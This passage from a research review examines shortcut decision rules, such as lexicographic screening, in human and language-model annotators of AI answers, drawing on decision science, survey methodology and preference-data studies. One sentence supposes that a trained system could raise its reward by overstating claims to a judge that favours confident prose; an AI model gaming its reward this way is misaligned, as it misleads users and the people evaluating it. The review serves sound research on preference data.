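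A cycle doesn't prove that someone took a shortcut, either. Tversky showed that people can choose in cycles while using all the information, if large differences count for more than in proportion to their size. In the earlier example, the answers with 0, 1 and 2 errors cover 2, 4 and 6 parts. Suppose each extra part adds one point, a gap of one error subtracts one point, and a gap of two errors subtracts five. The one-error answer then beats the clean one by a point, and the two-error answer beats the one-error answer by a point, but the clean answer beats the two-error one by a point. Tversky proved that when people add up differences in this way over three or more attributes, cycles are impossible only if the value of each difference is proportional to its size.

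### Saving effort at little cost

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, suggest that people choose a rule by weighing the effort it takes against its accuracy. They measure effort by counting the small mental operations in each rule, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. To weigh A against B, an annotator reads six levels, multiplies each by a weight, makes four additions and compares the totals, for 17 operations. An annotator who already knows that errors come first needs only three operations, two to read the error counts and one to compare them.

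Payne and colleagues then simulated ten rules on thousands of random choices with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. They scored a rule at 1 if it did as well as a full weighted sum and at 0 if it did no better than picking at random. When one attribute mattered far more than the others, the lexicographic rule scored about 0.90 with about 40% of the effort. When the attributes mattered about equally, equal weights scored 0.89 with roughly half the effort, provided that some options were worse than others on every attribute. When those inferior options were removed, satisficing and tallying did badly. Annotators face this harder kind of choice when they compare a pair like A and B, where each answer is better at something.

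Time limits changed which rule did best. When the simulation stopped after 50 operations, the accuracy of full weighing fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one setting, because time often ran out before it had covered all the options. Elimination by aspects fell only from an average of 0.69 to 0.56, and was the most accurate rule in three of the four settings. Checking every option on one or two attributes usually worked better than examining only some of the options thoroughly.

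The simulation has two weaknesses as a guide to annotation. It treats a weighted sum as the correct answer, so it cannot show whether a lexicographic rule suits someone whose priorities are lexicographic. It also treats every operation as equally hard, although an annotator can judge an answer's length at a glance and may need minutes to check a factual claim. Annotators who want to save effort might therefore decide based on what is easiest to see instead of what matters most.

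Payne and colleagues tested whether people adapt as the simulation suggests by tracking how students gathered information. Sixteen students at Duke University made 40 choices, each from a set of four gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was inside it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Some choices had a 15-second limit. As an incentive, the researchers played out one of each student's chosen gambles at the end for real money, up to $9.99.

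Under the time limit, students opened 17 boxes on average instead of 35, spent less time on each, and gave a larger share of their time to the most likely outcome. Payne and colleagues also compared moves within a gamble, which suggest weighing, with moves between gambles on the same outcome, which suggest a rule such as the lexicographic one. Their index runs from +1, when all moves are within gambles, to −1, when all are between them. The time limit shifted it only slightly, from −0.22 to −0.28, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Making one outcome much more likely than the rest had a larger effect, moving the index from −0.12 to −0.37.

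That larger shift is the better evidence for the theory. In the simulation, unequal probabilities made the lexicographic rule more accurate without changing the effort it took, so the students seem to have responded to how well a rule would work as well as how easy it was. They also improved with practice. The time limit hurt their choices mainly in the first 20 decisions, and by the second 20 they did about as well as without it. But the recordings show only where people looked, and a student who opens few boxes may still weigh everything in them.

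Later research broadly agrees. In a review of strategy selection, Pachur (2022) says that people rely more on rules that avoid trade-offs when they are short of time or doing a second task at the same time. He considers such rules appropriate when one attribute matters much more than the others, and weighting all attributes equally appropriate when they matter about equally or their importance is unknown. But people don't always adapt well. In the experiments in *When time is money*, where delay reduced the expected payoff, participants who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort.

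People also take shortcuts for reasons other than saving effort. Kohli and Jedidi cite research in which consumers used lexicographic rules because trade-offs were emotionally uncomfortable, and other work in which people used the most important attribute to choose between options they valued equally. The format of the question also matters. In the prominence effect, people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another.

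### When a simple rule predicts as well as weighing

Payne and colleagues treat simple rules as approximations to weighing. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that a simple rule can be just as good. In 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with several more demanding methods for judging which of two German cities was larger. Take-the-best did about as well as multiple regression, a standard way of estimating the best weight for each clue, although it used fewer clues.

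Part of the explanation is that a weighted sum with steep enough weights ranks options the same way as a lexicographic rule. For yes-or-no clues, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are steep enough. When the usefulness of clues falls off that steeply, ignoring those after the first one that distinguishes the options loses nothing. Regression also has to estimate its weights from a limited number of cases, and it can fit chance patterns in those cases. A rule with less to estimate is less prone to this error.

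In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig extended the argument from facts to preferences. According to their priority heuristic, people choosing between gambles with possible gains first compare the smallest gains, and stop if these differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain. Otherwise they compare the chances of the smallest gains, and stop if these differ by at least ten percentage points. If neither comparison settles the choice, they take the gamble with the higher top prize. Offered a certain $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, a person following this rule compares the smallest gains, $3,000 and $0, stops there and takes the certain money. About 80% of people chose it. Across 260 problems, the rule predicted majority choices better than cumulative prospect theory, a leading model in which people weigh amounts against chances.

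Birnbaum (2010) tested whether individuals decide this way. In one test, he checked whether two small improvements can change a choice together when neither can alone. Suppose an annotator picks a clean answer over one with an error. The annotator would still reject the flawed answer if it covered one more part or were a minute shorter, but would choose it if both were true. Someone who decides on one attribute at a time can't respond like that, because neither change is enough on its own. Across four studies, most people combined attributes and very few showed the cycles that the priority heuristic predicts, so a rule can predict what most people choose without describing how most of them decide.

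Successful prediction also doesn't show that a rule expresses what someone values. Take-the-best is well regarded because it accurately predicts facts, such as a city's population, that don't depend on the person guessing. An annotator's preference between A and B has no such external answer, so a rule can only be tested against the annotator's own choices, and it can predict those for reasons unrelated to what the annotator values.

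A rule that looks at only one quality can predict most choices even when people weigh several, partly because good qualities often go together. Suppose that in 90% of pairs, the answer with fewer errors also covers more. Someone who cares about both will pick that answer every time. Even if they choose coverage over accuracy in half of the remaining pairs, a rule that looks only at errors will predict 95% of their picks. Its mistakes are all in the pairs where accuracy and coverage conflict, which are the only pairs that show how much of one the person will give up for the other.

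Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between predicting a judgement and capturing how a person reached it. A neural network might accurately predict people's decisions about kidney patients while processing the information quite differently from them. One interviewee worried about this with AI, saying "They don't think like me". People may reasonably want a system that shares their reasons, particularly in cases they were never asked to decide.

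### How many people use these rules?

*Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* (Scott, 2002), which covers out-of-hours medical care, is the largest of the studies here. Based on choices alone, about 76% of respondents had a dominant preference for being listened to, a short wait or a familiar practice, assuming no one is counted twice. Scott's overall figure, which also takes stated rankings into account, is 45%.

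Scott found that the complexity of the choices and people's past experience of care influenced who had a dominant preference. The link with complexity suggests that some respondents were saving effort, while the link with experience suggests that others had a real reason for their priority. When he analysed people with dominant preferences separately, their answers pointed to different policies. Scott warns that an analyst who assumes people make trade-offs may overestimate the benefit of a small improvement. If patients care about waiting time only once it falls below some target, they don't benefit from a cut that misses the target.

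In 2001, Kohli and Jedidi collected more detailed data from fewer people. They asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 laptops from 1 to 100, based on price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. Each student's ratings imply an order within each of the 120 possible pairs of laptops, and the researchers looked for the rule that best reproduced those orderings. A weighted sum was best for 23 students. They assigned the other 46, or two-thirds, to some kind of lexicographic rule.

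Only 14 of those students fitted the standard lexicographic rule. Another 28 fitted a version that allows ties between levels of an attribute. Most of these students ranked Dell and Compaq equally, above an unbranded machine, and most saw no difference between 64 and 96 megabytes of memory. Three more ranked particular levels instead of whole attributes. One of them put every Dell first, then sorted by price, and then preferred Compaq to an unbranded laptop. The last student combined both variations.

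The two-thirds figure depends on Kohli and Jedidi's decision to assign a lexicographic rule unless a weighted sum fitted significantly better. For the 46 students, the two kinds of model were about equally good at predicting a laptop left out of the analysis, with average rank correlations of 0.78 for the lexicographic rules and 0.77 for the weighted sum. The data are therefore consistent with a shortcut but don't rule out weighing. Noise makes the two harder to tell apart. In simulations of people who did weigh, when 5% of the comparisons were wrong, a weighted sum predicted 4 to 8 percentage points more pairs correctly than the most flexible lexicographic rule. When 20% were wrong, the advantage was at most 4 points. Kohli and Jedidi nevertheless report that their procedure usually identified the right model.

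The kidney interviews show how people combine rules. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 participants online between January and July 2024 and asked each to explain three decisions. One was a dilemma built from two features the participant had called relevant. The other two came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same patients again. Fourteen participants chose patient A in one of these harder cases, and 12 did in the other.

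Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other nonlinear way. Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, the range they had heard was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Others ignored features on which the patients were close. The participant who looked at dependents only if the expected years of life were similar was using a lexicographic semiorder. The importance of a feature could also depend on the other features. One participant put more weight on waiting time in a case where the patients were more alike in other respects.

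People who counted points didn't always rely on the tally alone. In one case, a participant gave patient A three points and patient B two, then added that dependents and years of life counted for more. In another case, the same participant used the most important feature to break a tie. When every relevant feature favoured the same patient, people decided quickly and didn't need to reveal which feature mattered most to them.

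At least one participant simplified for a considered reason rather than to save effort, treating dependents as a yes-or-no matter and explaining that a child's loss of a parent was enormous whether it happened to one child or two. This view about suffering would look like a cut-off in the data. Four participants changed their minds during the interview about what mattered, and six were unsure of their judgements, so even a careful account of someone's rule may describe only one stage of their thinking.

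The 45%, the two-thirds and the half measure different things. Scott counted people whose choices and stated ranking both pointed to one attribute. Kohli and Jedidi counted people whose ratings a lexicographic rule (including one with tied levels) could fit about as well as a weighted sum. Keswani and colleagues counted explanations, and their categories overlap, with one participant counted both among those who followed a strict order of features and among those who assigned points.

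The definition of lexicographic choice can change the share of people counted as using it more than any difference between the groups does. In Kohli and Jedidi's data, 20% of people fit the standard lexicographic rule, and 67% fit either that rule or one of its variants. In Scott's data, the share is 76%, or 45% if people's stated rankings must also agree with their choices.

Whether people take a shortcut also depends on the options. Tversky showed three sets of gambles to another 36 students, and 13 met his test for a lexicographic semiorder in the original set. Only 6 met it in the set with wider gaps in probability, and 8 in the set with narrower gaps in payoff.

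Asking fewer questions can also raise the share of people who seem never to make trade-offs. If a respondent weighs every attribute and picks the option that is better on the top one 70% of the time, they have a 24% chance of doing so on all four questions in a short survey, which would make them look lexicographic. With sixteen questions, the chance is about 0.3%.

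## Do people and models that judge AI answers take these shortcuts?

Some language models choose by a single attribute, at least among the options researchers have offered them. Much less is known about human annotators. Researchers have measured how strongly annotators favour long, well-formatted or confident answers, but mostly by pooling many people's choices, which can't show how any one person decides.

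### Which attributes go with a pick

By 2024, studies had found that annotators often favour longer answers, and that training on HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, made models overconfident. Those studies tested for attributes that researchers already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used software to find the attributes instead. They turned the difference between the two answers in each pair into a list of numbers, then trained a small network to represent that difference with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, while holding length constant.

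They analysed seven public datasets. These are some of the effects:

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 points |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 points |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 points |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
| Uncertain or deflecting instead of direct | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
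| Firm opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 points |
| Definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 points |

Confidence helps in some places and hurts in others. Refusals do badly on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, but HH-RLHF annotators preferred refusals of dangerous requests. The Reddit figure comes from votes on people's comments, so it is weak evidence about AI answers. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) also used Reddit votes and found that the important attributes vary by community, with scholarly groups rewarding verbosity and support groups rewarding empathy.

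Together, the features predicted picks with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that read the full answers scored only 0.766. A few nameable attributes therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but both methods fail to predict many of people's choices.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their analysis leaves out accuracy and can't show how annotators weigh errors against coverage.

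*BA-DPO* (2026) analysed judgements from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers with four judgements on each. In 59% of the judgements it analysed, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the evaluators favoured the longer one by 2.7 to 1. They favoured answers with markdown formatting over answers without it by the same ratio. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a much weaker effect of length, with chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The two findings are compatible because most pairs in the second paper were nearly equal in length, so they can't show much about its effect.

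A longer answer often covers more of the question, so a preference for length may be a preference for coverage. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of judgements on chatbots. Good answers may tend to look different from bad ones, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of voters looked only at the surface.

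An attribute's apparent effect can be misleading in other ways too. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability lost 34 points. Most of the dataset's annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked.

### Why a strong average does not show screening

Someone who weighs every attribute can still care most about one. The annotator in the earlier example gives one error more weight than one part or one minute, but usually picks answer B, which has an error, because it covers four more parts.

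The 2.7 to 1 ratio in *BA-DPO* combines all evaluators' judgements, so it can't be used to tell how each person chose. It means that the longer answer won 73% of the time. This could happen if every evaluator weighed length against other things and chose the longer answer in 73% of pairs. It could also happen if nobody weighed anything, and 73% of evaluators always picked the longer answer while 27% always picked the shorter one, assuming they all judged the same number of such pairs. MultiPref's 227 evaluators made about 184 judgements each on average, so an analyst could distinguish these extremes by looking at each person's record.

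Movva and colleagues looked at individual annotators in Community Alignment, who differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points. Most favoured bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting this preference separately for each person, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by at most 1.1%. The small gain is little evidence that format alone decides most choices, but the method would be poor at detecting a few people for whom it does. It assumes that the strength of the preference follows a bell curve across annotators, and someone who always decides on format would need an infinite weight on it.

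To show that an annotator is screening, a researcher would have to find that the annotator's choices stay the same however the other attributes change. With answers A and B, the researcher would keep B's single error while raising its coverage and cutting its reading time, on questions with far more than six parts. If the annotator still picked the error-free answer every time, none of the gains tested would have made up for the error. Pairs with equal numbers of errors would then show whether the annotator uses coverage to break ties or ignores it. The researcher would need to repeat each comparison because annotators are inconsistent.

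We know of no study that gives annotators of AI answers this test, though one may exist. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. A language model had written each piece at one of three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers picked the better one in 67% of comparisons. But the levels were meant to differ in overall quality rather than in one attribute at a time, so these choices can't show whether a lawyer would accept a loss on one attribute for a gain on another.

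Two other studies offer partial evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how annotators move through the prompt and the two answers, which could identify someone who never reads one of them. But as with the students who opened boxes on a screen, reading something isn't the same as weighing it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people about 21 pairs of answers on which AI judges had disagreed. The raters agreed 93% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute, such as detail, but only 58% of the time about which answer was better. They mostly saw the same differences but often disagreed about which answer those differences favored, either because they traded attributes off at different rates or because each put a different attribute first.

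### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, and researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people choose who should receive a donated kidney. The study combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no major problems and skin cancer in remission) into eight imaginary patients. It then collected choices on all 28 possible pairs from 289 people and from 30 runs of each model.

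Several models chose between patients based on a single attribute. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently favoured the younger patient, regardless of either patient's drinking habits or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to put age first, but they could favour an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Dickerson and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as close to a lexicographic ordering and the human choices as more sensitive to context.

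The human half of that comparison is weaker than it looks, because the results combine everyone's choices. Suppose 40% of people decide strictly by age, 30% strictly by drinking, and 30% by health first and then age. Between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, 70% choose the young patient. If the young patient also has cancer, 60% choose the old one. The majority choice changes as if people were weighing all three attributes, although each person follows a strict rule. The interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that real people use a mixture of strategies, but the pooled choices can't show whether they do.

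The evidence about the models is stronger, since all 30 runs come from the same system. But whenever the patients' ages differed, the gap was 40 years. A model that weighed age heavily would also choose the younger patient every time with a gap that large, and might switch if the gap were five years. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they were choosing between patients rather than judging AI answers.

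In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, on choices between drugs, policies and software. Each option had four attributes at a low, medium or high level, and each was better than the other on at least one. They fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices, and it predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. Treating all attributes as equally important predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option was better predicted 63.4%, so these models were doing more than tallying.

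Freedman and Toni did not test a lexicographic rule, so the 80.4% doesn't exclude one, but the weights they report for two of the models are more informative. When Qwen3-14B compared policies, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance and safety 22% each, and ease of implementation 16%. A one-level advantage in both compliance and safety would therefore outweigh a one-level advantage in effectiveness. Under a lexicographic rule, a one-level advantage in effectiveness would have to outweigh two-level disadvantages on all the other attributes, which would require more than two-thirds of the weight. When Ministral-3-14B judged software, its top attribute had 38%.

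However, these weights describe average behaviour. Across the whole experiment, when the same problem was repeated with the order of options and attributes varied, only 73% of pairs of choices agreed. A model that considered only effectiveness in one run and only safety in the next could appear, on average, to weigh both.

Asking the model which attribute mattered doesn't resolve this, because the attribute it named matched the one with the largest fitted influence only 61% of the time. In three settings, Freedman and Toni took the cases where the two attributes differed and made the options equal on one of them. The model's choice changed 60% of the time when they equalized the attribute with the largest fitted influence, and 31% of the time when they equalized the one the model had named.

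Cao and colleagues gave 21 models 50,013 pairs of AI answers to judge, as annotators do. They asked which answer was better overall, then asked separately which had more of each of 87 attributes. A weighted sum of the attribute judgements predicted about 82% of the overall verdicts. The weights varied considerably between models. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B put following instructions above correctness. These results are consistent with weighing, but again nobody compared the weighted sum with a lexicographic rule. The attribute judgements also recorded only which answer had more of an attribute, so one extra error counted the same as five. They therefore can't show how much of one attribute a model would give up for more of another.

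A judge may also fail to respond to an attribute that ought to matter. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and asked seven AI judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the style, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it more certain. A judge has to detect a difference before it can weigh it, though this study didn't test trade-offs because the judges were assessing a single quality.

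### Replacing human labels with model labels

Two of the 17 public sources that Cao and colleagues used, Nectar and UltraFeedback, rely on AI-generated preferences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* observes that the preferences of reward models, rather than those of human annotators, control what a trained system produces, even though they may be less rich and accurate.

None of these studies trained a system on a model's labels instead of human ones and measured how its trade-offs changed. The closest experiment shows that a reward model can learn a priority from relatively few labels. LMArena voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of those labels, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The effects on trade-offs described next are inferences from this experiment and from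 the mathematics of the Bradley-Terry model.

If a judge decides by one attribute, its labels don't show what would make up for a loss on that attribute. Human labels muddle together different people's preferences, but some annotators pick B over A, so the reward model can at least learn that coverage can sometimes make up for an error. Labels from a single judge that always picks the answer with fewer errors would lack that information. The reward model's apparent exchange rate between errors and coverage would then depend on the range of answers and the training settings, as it does when the labels come from a person who follows a strict rule.

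A consistent judge would also exaggerate the difference between two answers. In one set of kidney choices, 17% of human responses went against the majority, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. The Bradley-Terry model would put two answers' scores 1.6 points apart if judgments split as the human responses did, and 3.5 points apart if they split as GPT-4o's did. With the larger gap, training would push the system much harder towards the winning answer. If the judge favors confident prose and doesn't notice when a claim is stated with more certainty, a system could also raise its score by overstating its claims.

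Developers can train a judge to match human choices more closely. Cao and colleagues refitted the weights given to their judges' attribute judgements, using labels from people, AI systems and benchmarks, and average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-14B on 3,960 kidney-allocation choices made by people, which raised its accuracy on further choices by the same people from 58% to 77%. In both cases, though, the judge learns to reproduce people's choices, including any they made by taking a shortcut.

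## How can a shortcut be told from a real priority?

An annotator who picks the error-free answer in every comparison may have a firm priority or may be saving effort. A third possibility is that the answers with errors were never good enough in other ways to make up for the errors. Researchers have studied this third possibility most closely in transport surveys, where they control the terms of each choice.

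### When the right offer never comes up

An annotator might accept one more error only if the answer covers at least eight more parts of the question. No answer can do that on a six-part question, so the annotator will never accept the extra error there, but sometimes will on a twenty-part question.

Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, describe survey choices as setting limits on how much a person values time. Suppose a commuter can pay €1.80 for a 33-minute drive or €2.26 for a 27-minute one, a simplified version of a choice from the Norwegian surveys by Killi and colleagues. The faster trip costs 46 cents more and saves six minutes, which works out at €4.60 an hour. A commuter who takes it values an hour at €4.60 or more, and one who refuses it values an hour at €4.60 or less. Someone who accepts some faster trips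 and refuses others therefore gives both a lower and an upper limit. A commuter who always takes the faster trip gives only a lower limit, and might refuse to pay one cent more than the highest price in the survey or might pay any price.

Killi and colleagues found several signs that the offers were the main problem. Before making any choices, respondents in two of the surveys rated how much the gap between each attribute's best and worst levels mattered to them. In a survey of car commuters, 77% of the lexicographic answers came from people who had called the gap in their chosen attribute "very important", compared with 42% among those who traded. Higher-income respondents were more likely to choose the fastest trip every time, and lower-income public transport users in Oslo were more likely to choose the cheapest. Strong but limited preferences would produce this pattern, although a strict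 priority could also vary with income.

The car commuters also answered three blocks of nine choices, and comparing the blocks gives a better clue. In each block, between 17% and 22% picked the faster trip all nine times, but only 8.3% did so in all three blocks. Most people who looked lexicographic in one block must therefore have picked a slower trip at least once in another.

In the third block, the researchers cut the spread of times and prices from 25% either side of the usual trip to 10%. The share who always chose the fastest trip fell from 19% to 17%, although one might expect it to rise if narrow ranges cause lexicographic answers. A likely reason is that the time savings and extra costs shrank together, so a minute saved cost about as much as before. Widening the range of every attribute equally would be just as ineffective, so a test of annotators should increase the coverage offered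 while keeping the number of extra errors fixed.

Killi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kjartan Sælensminde among others, point out that the two causes bias estimates in opposite directions. If respondents are simplifying, the analysis exaggerates the value of the attribute they focus on. If the range is too narrow, it probably understates that value, since the estimate can't go far beyond the best offer in the survey. An analyst who mistakes one cause for the other would therefore correct the estimate in the wrong direction.

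### What each test can separate

The most direct check is to keep improving the option that someone rejects. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, did this in a health survey by adjusting each new trade-off to the respondent's previous answer. A switch shows that the original range was too narrow. An annotator who never switches is harder to interpret, because they may be refusing on principle or may be reading only the error counts and missing the improvement. Hess and colleagues warn that very generous offers can also make a survey unrealistic, and Killi and colleagues add that wider ranges may complicate the task enough to encourage the shortcuts it is meant to detect.

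Killi and colleagues suggest a way round this, but they lacked the data to try it. A researcher could randomly give some respondents wider ranges and others more complicated choices. If wider ranges reduce lexicographic answering, poor offers were part of the cause, and if more complicated choices increase it, simplification was too. Because the test compares groups, it wouldn't identify which individuals were simplifying.

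Repeating a question catches people who answer at random. In a survey of 296 travellers in South Yorkshire that Hess and colleagues reanalysed, the last two of twelve choices were copies of earlier ones. About 14% of respondents changed their answer to the first copy and 5% to the second. The second copy came only three questions after the original, so some people may have remembered what they said. Swapping the two options between left and right also exposes anyone who always picks the same side. Someone who looks only at errors will give the same answer each time, whether they are taking a shortcut or errors are their real priority.

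A pair in which one option is worse on every attribute tests whether respondents are paying attention. A Danish survey of 2,197 travellers included such a pair as its sixth question, and the researchers dropped anyone who chose the worse option. Lexicographic respondents pass easily, because the better option is also better on the attribute they care about most.

Researchers can also ask people which attributes they used. Among the car commuters whose answers looked lexicographic, only 36% said that a single attribute had decided their choices, compared with 12% of those who traded. The other 64% may have weighed everything and found the offers poor, or may not have noticed how narrowly they were choosing. When Killi and colleagues asked people who named one attribute why it had been decisive, most said that the others mattered little, and very few said they wanted to make the task easier.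 These answers are evidence of real priorities only if people recognise a shortcut when they take one and are willing to admit it. *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, a study of health choices, had respondents think aloud as they chose, then compared what they said with the results of the built-in tests.

Eye tracking can show that an annotator never looked at the second half of a long answer, which would rule out careful weighing of the answer's coverage. But it can't distinguish a strict priority from haste, because either could lead the annotator to skip that half. Response times are also ambiguous, since a quick judgment can come from a clear opinion or from impatience.

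A researcher could also ask annotators whether they agree with the rule they seem to follow, which none of these tests involves. The question could be: "Your choices suggest that you would never accept an extra factual error, however much more of the question an answer covered. Is that right?" The annotator could endorse the rule, limit it to serious errors, or withdraw it. A concrete case would help, because people can recognise their own rule without seeing its consequences. Tversky's student, for example, described his method but denied that it would make his choices circular. However, some people will defend a rule just to appear consistent, and others will abandon it because the question sounds like criticism.

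| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the rejected option | An offer at which the annotator would trade | Whether someone who never switches is refusing or not looking |
| Repeating a question with the sides swapped | Guessing, or a habit of picking one side | The reason for any rule the annotator applies consistently |
| Including an option that is worse on everything | Inattention | Whether the annotator would trade when attributes conflict |
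| Asking which attributes mattered | Whether the annotator knows they ignored one | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Response times and eye tracking | Information the annotator never read | Why they didn't read it, and how they used the rest |
| Showing the annotator their rule | Whether they accept it on reflection | Whether they are only trying to seem consistent |

### Why a consistent shortcut passes

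Of these tests, consistency checks are the easiest to add to a large annotation project, and researchers have already applied them to data about AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the responses used in RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. They looked for cases in which one person gave very similar material scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score AI answers, this happened in 20% of the similar pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is, it happened in 36%. The median annotator contradicted themselves on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. (The median can differ from the overall rate because it counts each annotator once, however many pairs they scored.)

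Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where identical exchanges received contradictory scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. One annotator, for example, scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because all 44 cases were contradictory, they don't show how common either type is among annotations in general.

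In PluriHarms, annotators who contradicted themselves less rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They don't claim the new verdicts are better, and they leave open whether such a filter would improve a reward model.

Part of the 13-point gap may come from the rating scale. An annotator who scores every request that mentions a weapon at 100 cannot contradict themselves on those requests, whereas one who considers the purpose and level of detail will sometimes score similar requests differently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", their answers will be perfectly consistent even if the developer meant something broader.

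In the Danish travel survey, each choice was between a cheaper trip and a faster one. About 22% of respondents always took the cheaper trip or always took the faster one, and Hess and colleagues note that these people could not contradict themselves by definition. A contradiction here means paying more to save an hour in one question than the same person refused to pay in another. Apart from these people and a few who always picked the same side, 1,699 respondents traded cost against time, and 68% of them contradicted themselves at least once. The noise in a random utility model would produce some of these contradictions.

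Filtering annotators for consistency can therefore remove people who weigh trade-offs while keeping those who screen. In the earlier invented group, 60% of annotators weigh answers A and B, picking B 69% of the time, and 40% screen on errors and always pick A. If a developer asks about four pairs like this one, twice each, and drops anyone who changes an answer, everyone who screens passes. A person who weighs gives the same answer to a repeated pair with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or 0.57, and to all four with probability 0.57⁴, or about 0.11. Screeners then make up 86% of the remaining annotators instead of 40%, and B's share of the picks drops from 41% to 12%, although most of the original group leaned towards B.

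### When people change their minds

Researchers who repeat questions also assume that a person's view should stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) followed 404 people who chose between kidney patients in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs of patients came back twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly split. People who took longer to decide were also slightly less consistent.

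The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and measured how many features it relied on. The participants whose answers and models were most stable relied on relatively few features from the start, and on even fewer as the sessions went on. The least stable participants kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this unstable group than for the most stable one. Developers who prefer predictable annotators would therefore tend to select people who base their choices on few features.

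Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the narrowing. People may have grown tired and fallen back on the feature they considered most important, in which case a developer should give more weight to their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the decisions, in which case the later answers are better. The narrowing continued across sessions that could be days apart, so tiredness within a single session can't fully explain it, but boredom with the whole study might carry over between sessions. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well. For participants who use many features and are still inconsistent, they suggest pointing out the contradictions, though they did not test whether this helps. These participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, so the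 6% to 20% may not apply to people who compare AI answers.

### Should developers delete these answers?

Health researchers have sometimes deleted answers that failed a rationality test or looked lexicographic. In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) advise caution. They argue that many answers labelled irrational may be valid preferences, though they don't claim that every answer is rational. Deleting them can make the sample less representative of the people surveyed and the estimates less precise. They add that random utility models may be able to handle such answers without deletion.

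How much deletion matters is clear from the Danish data. Hess and colleagues first estimated that travellers would pay 38 kroner to save an hour. They then tried removing different groups:

| Respondents removed | Value of an hour (kroner) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | – |
| Those who always chose the cheapest trip | 56 | +48% |
| Those who always chose the fastest trip | 28 | −25% |
| Both groups | 44 | +17% |

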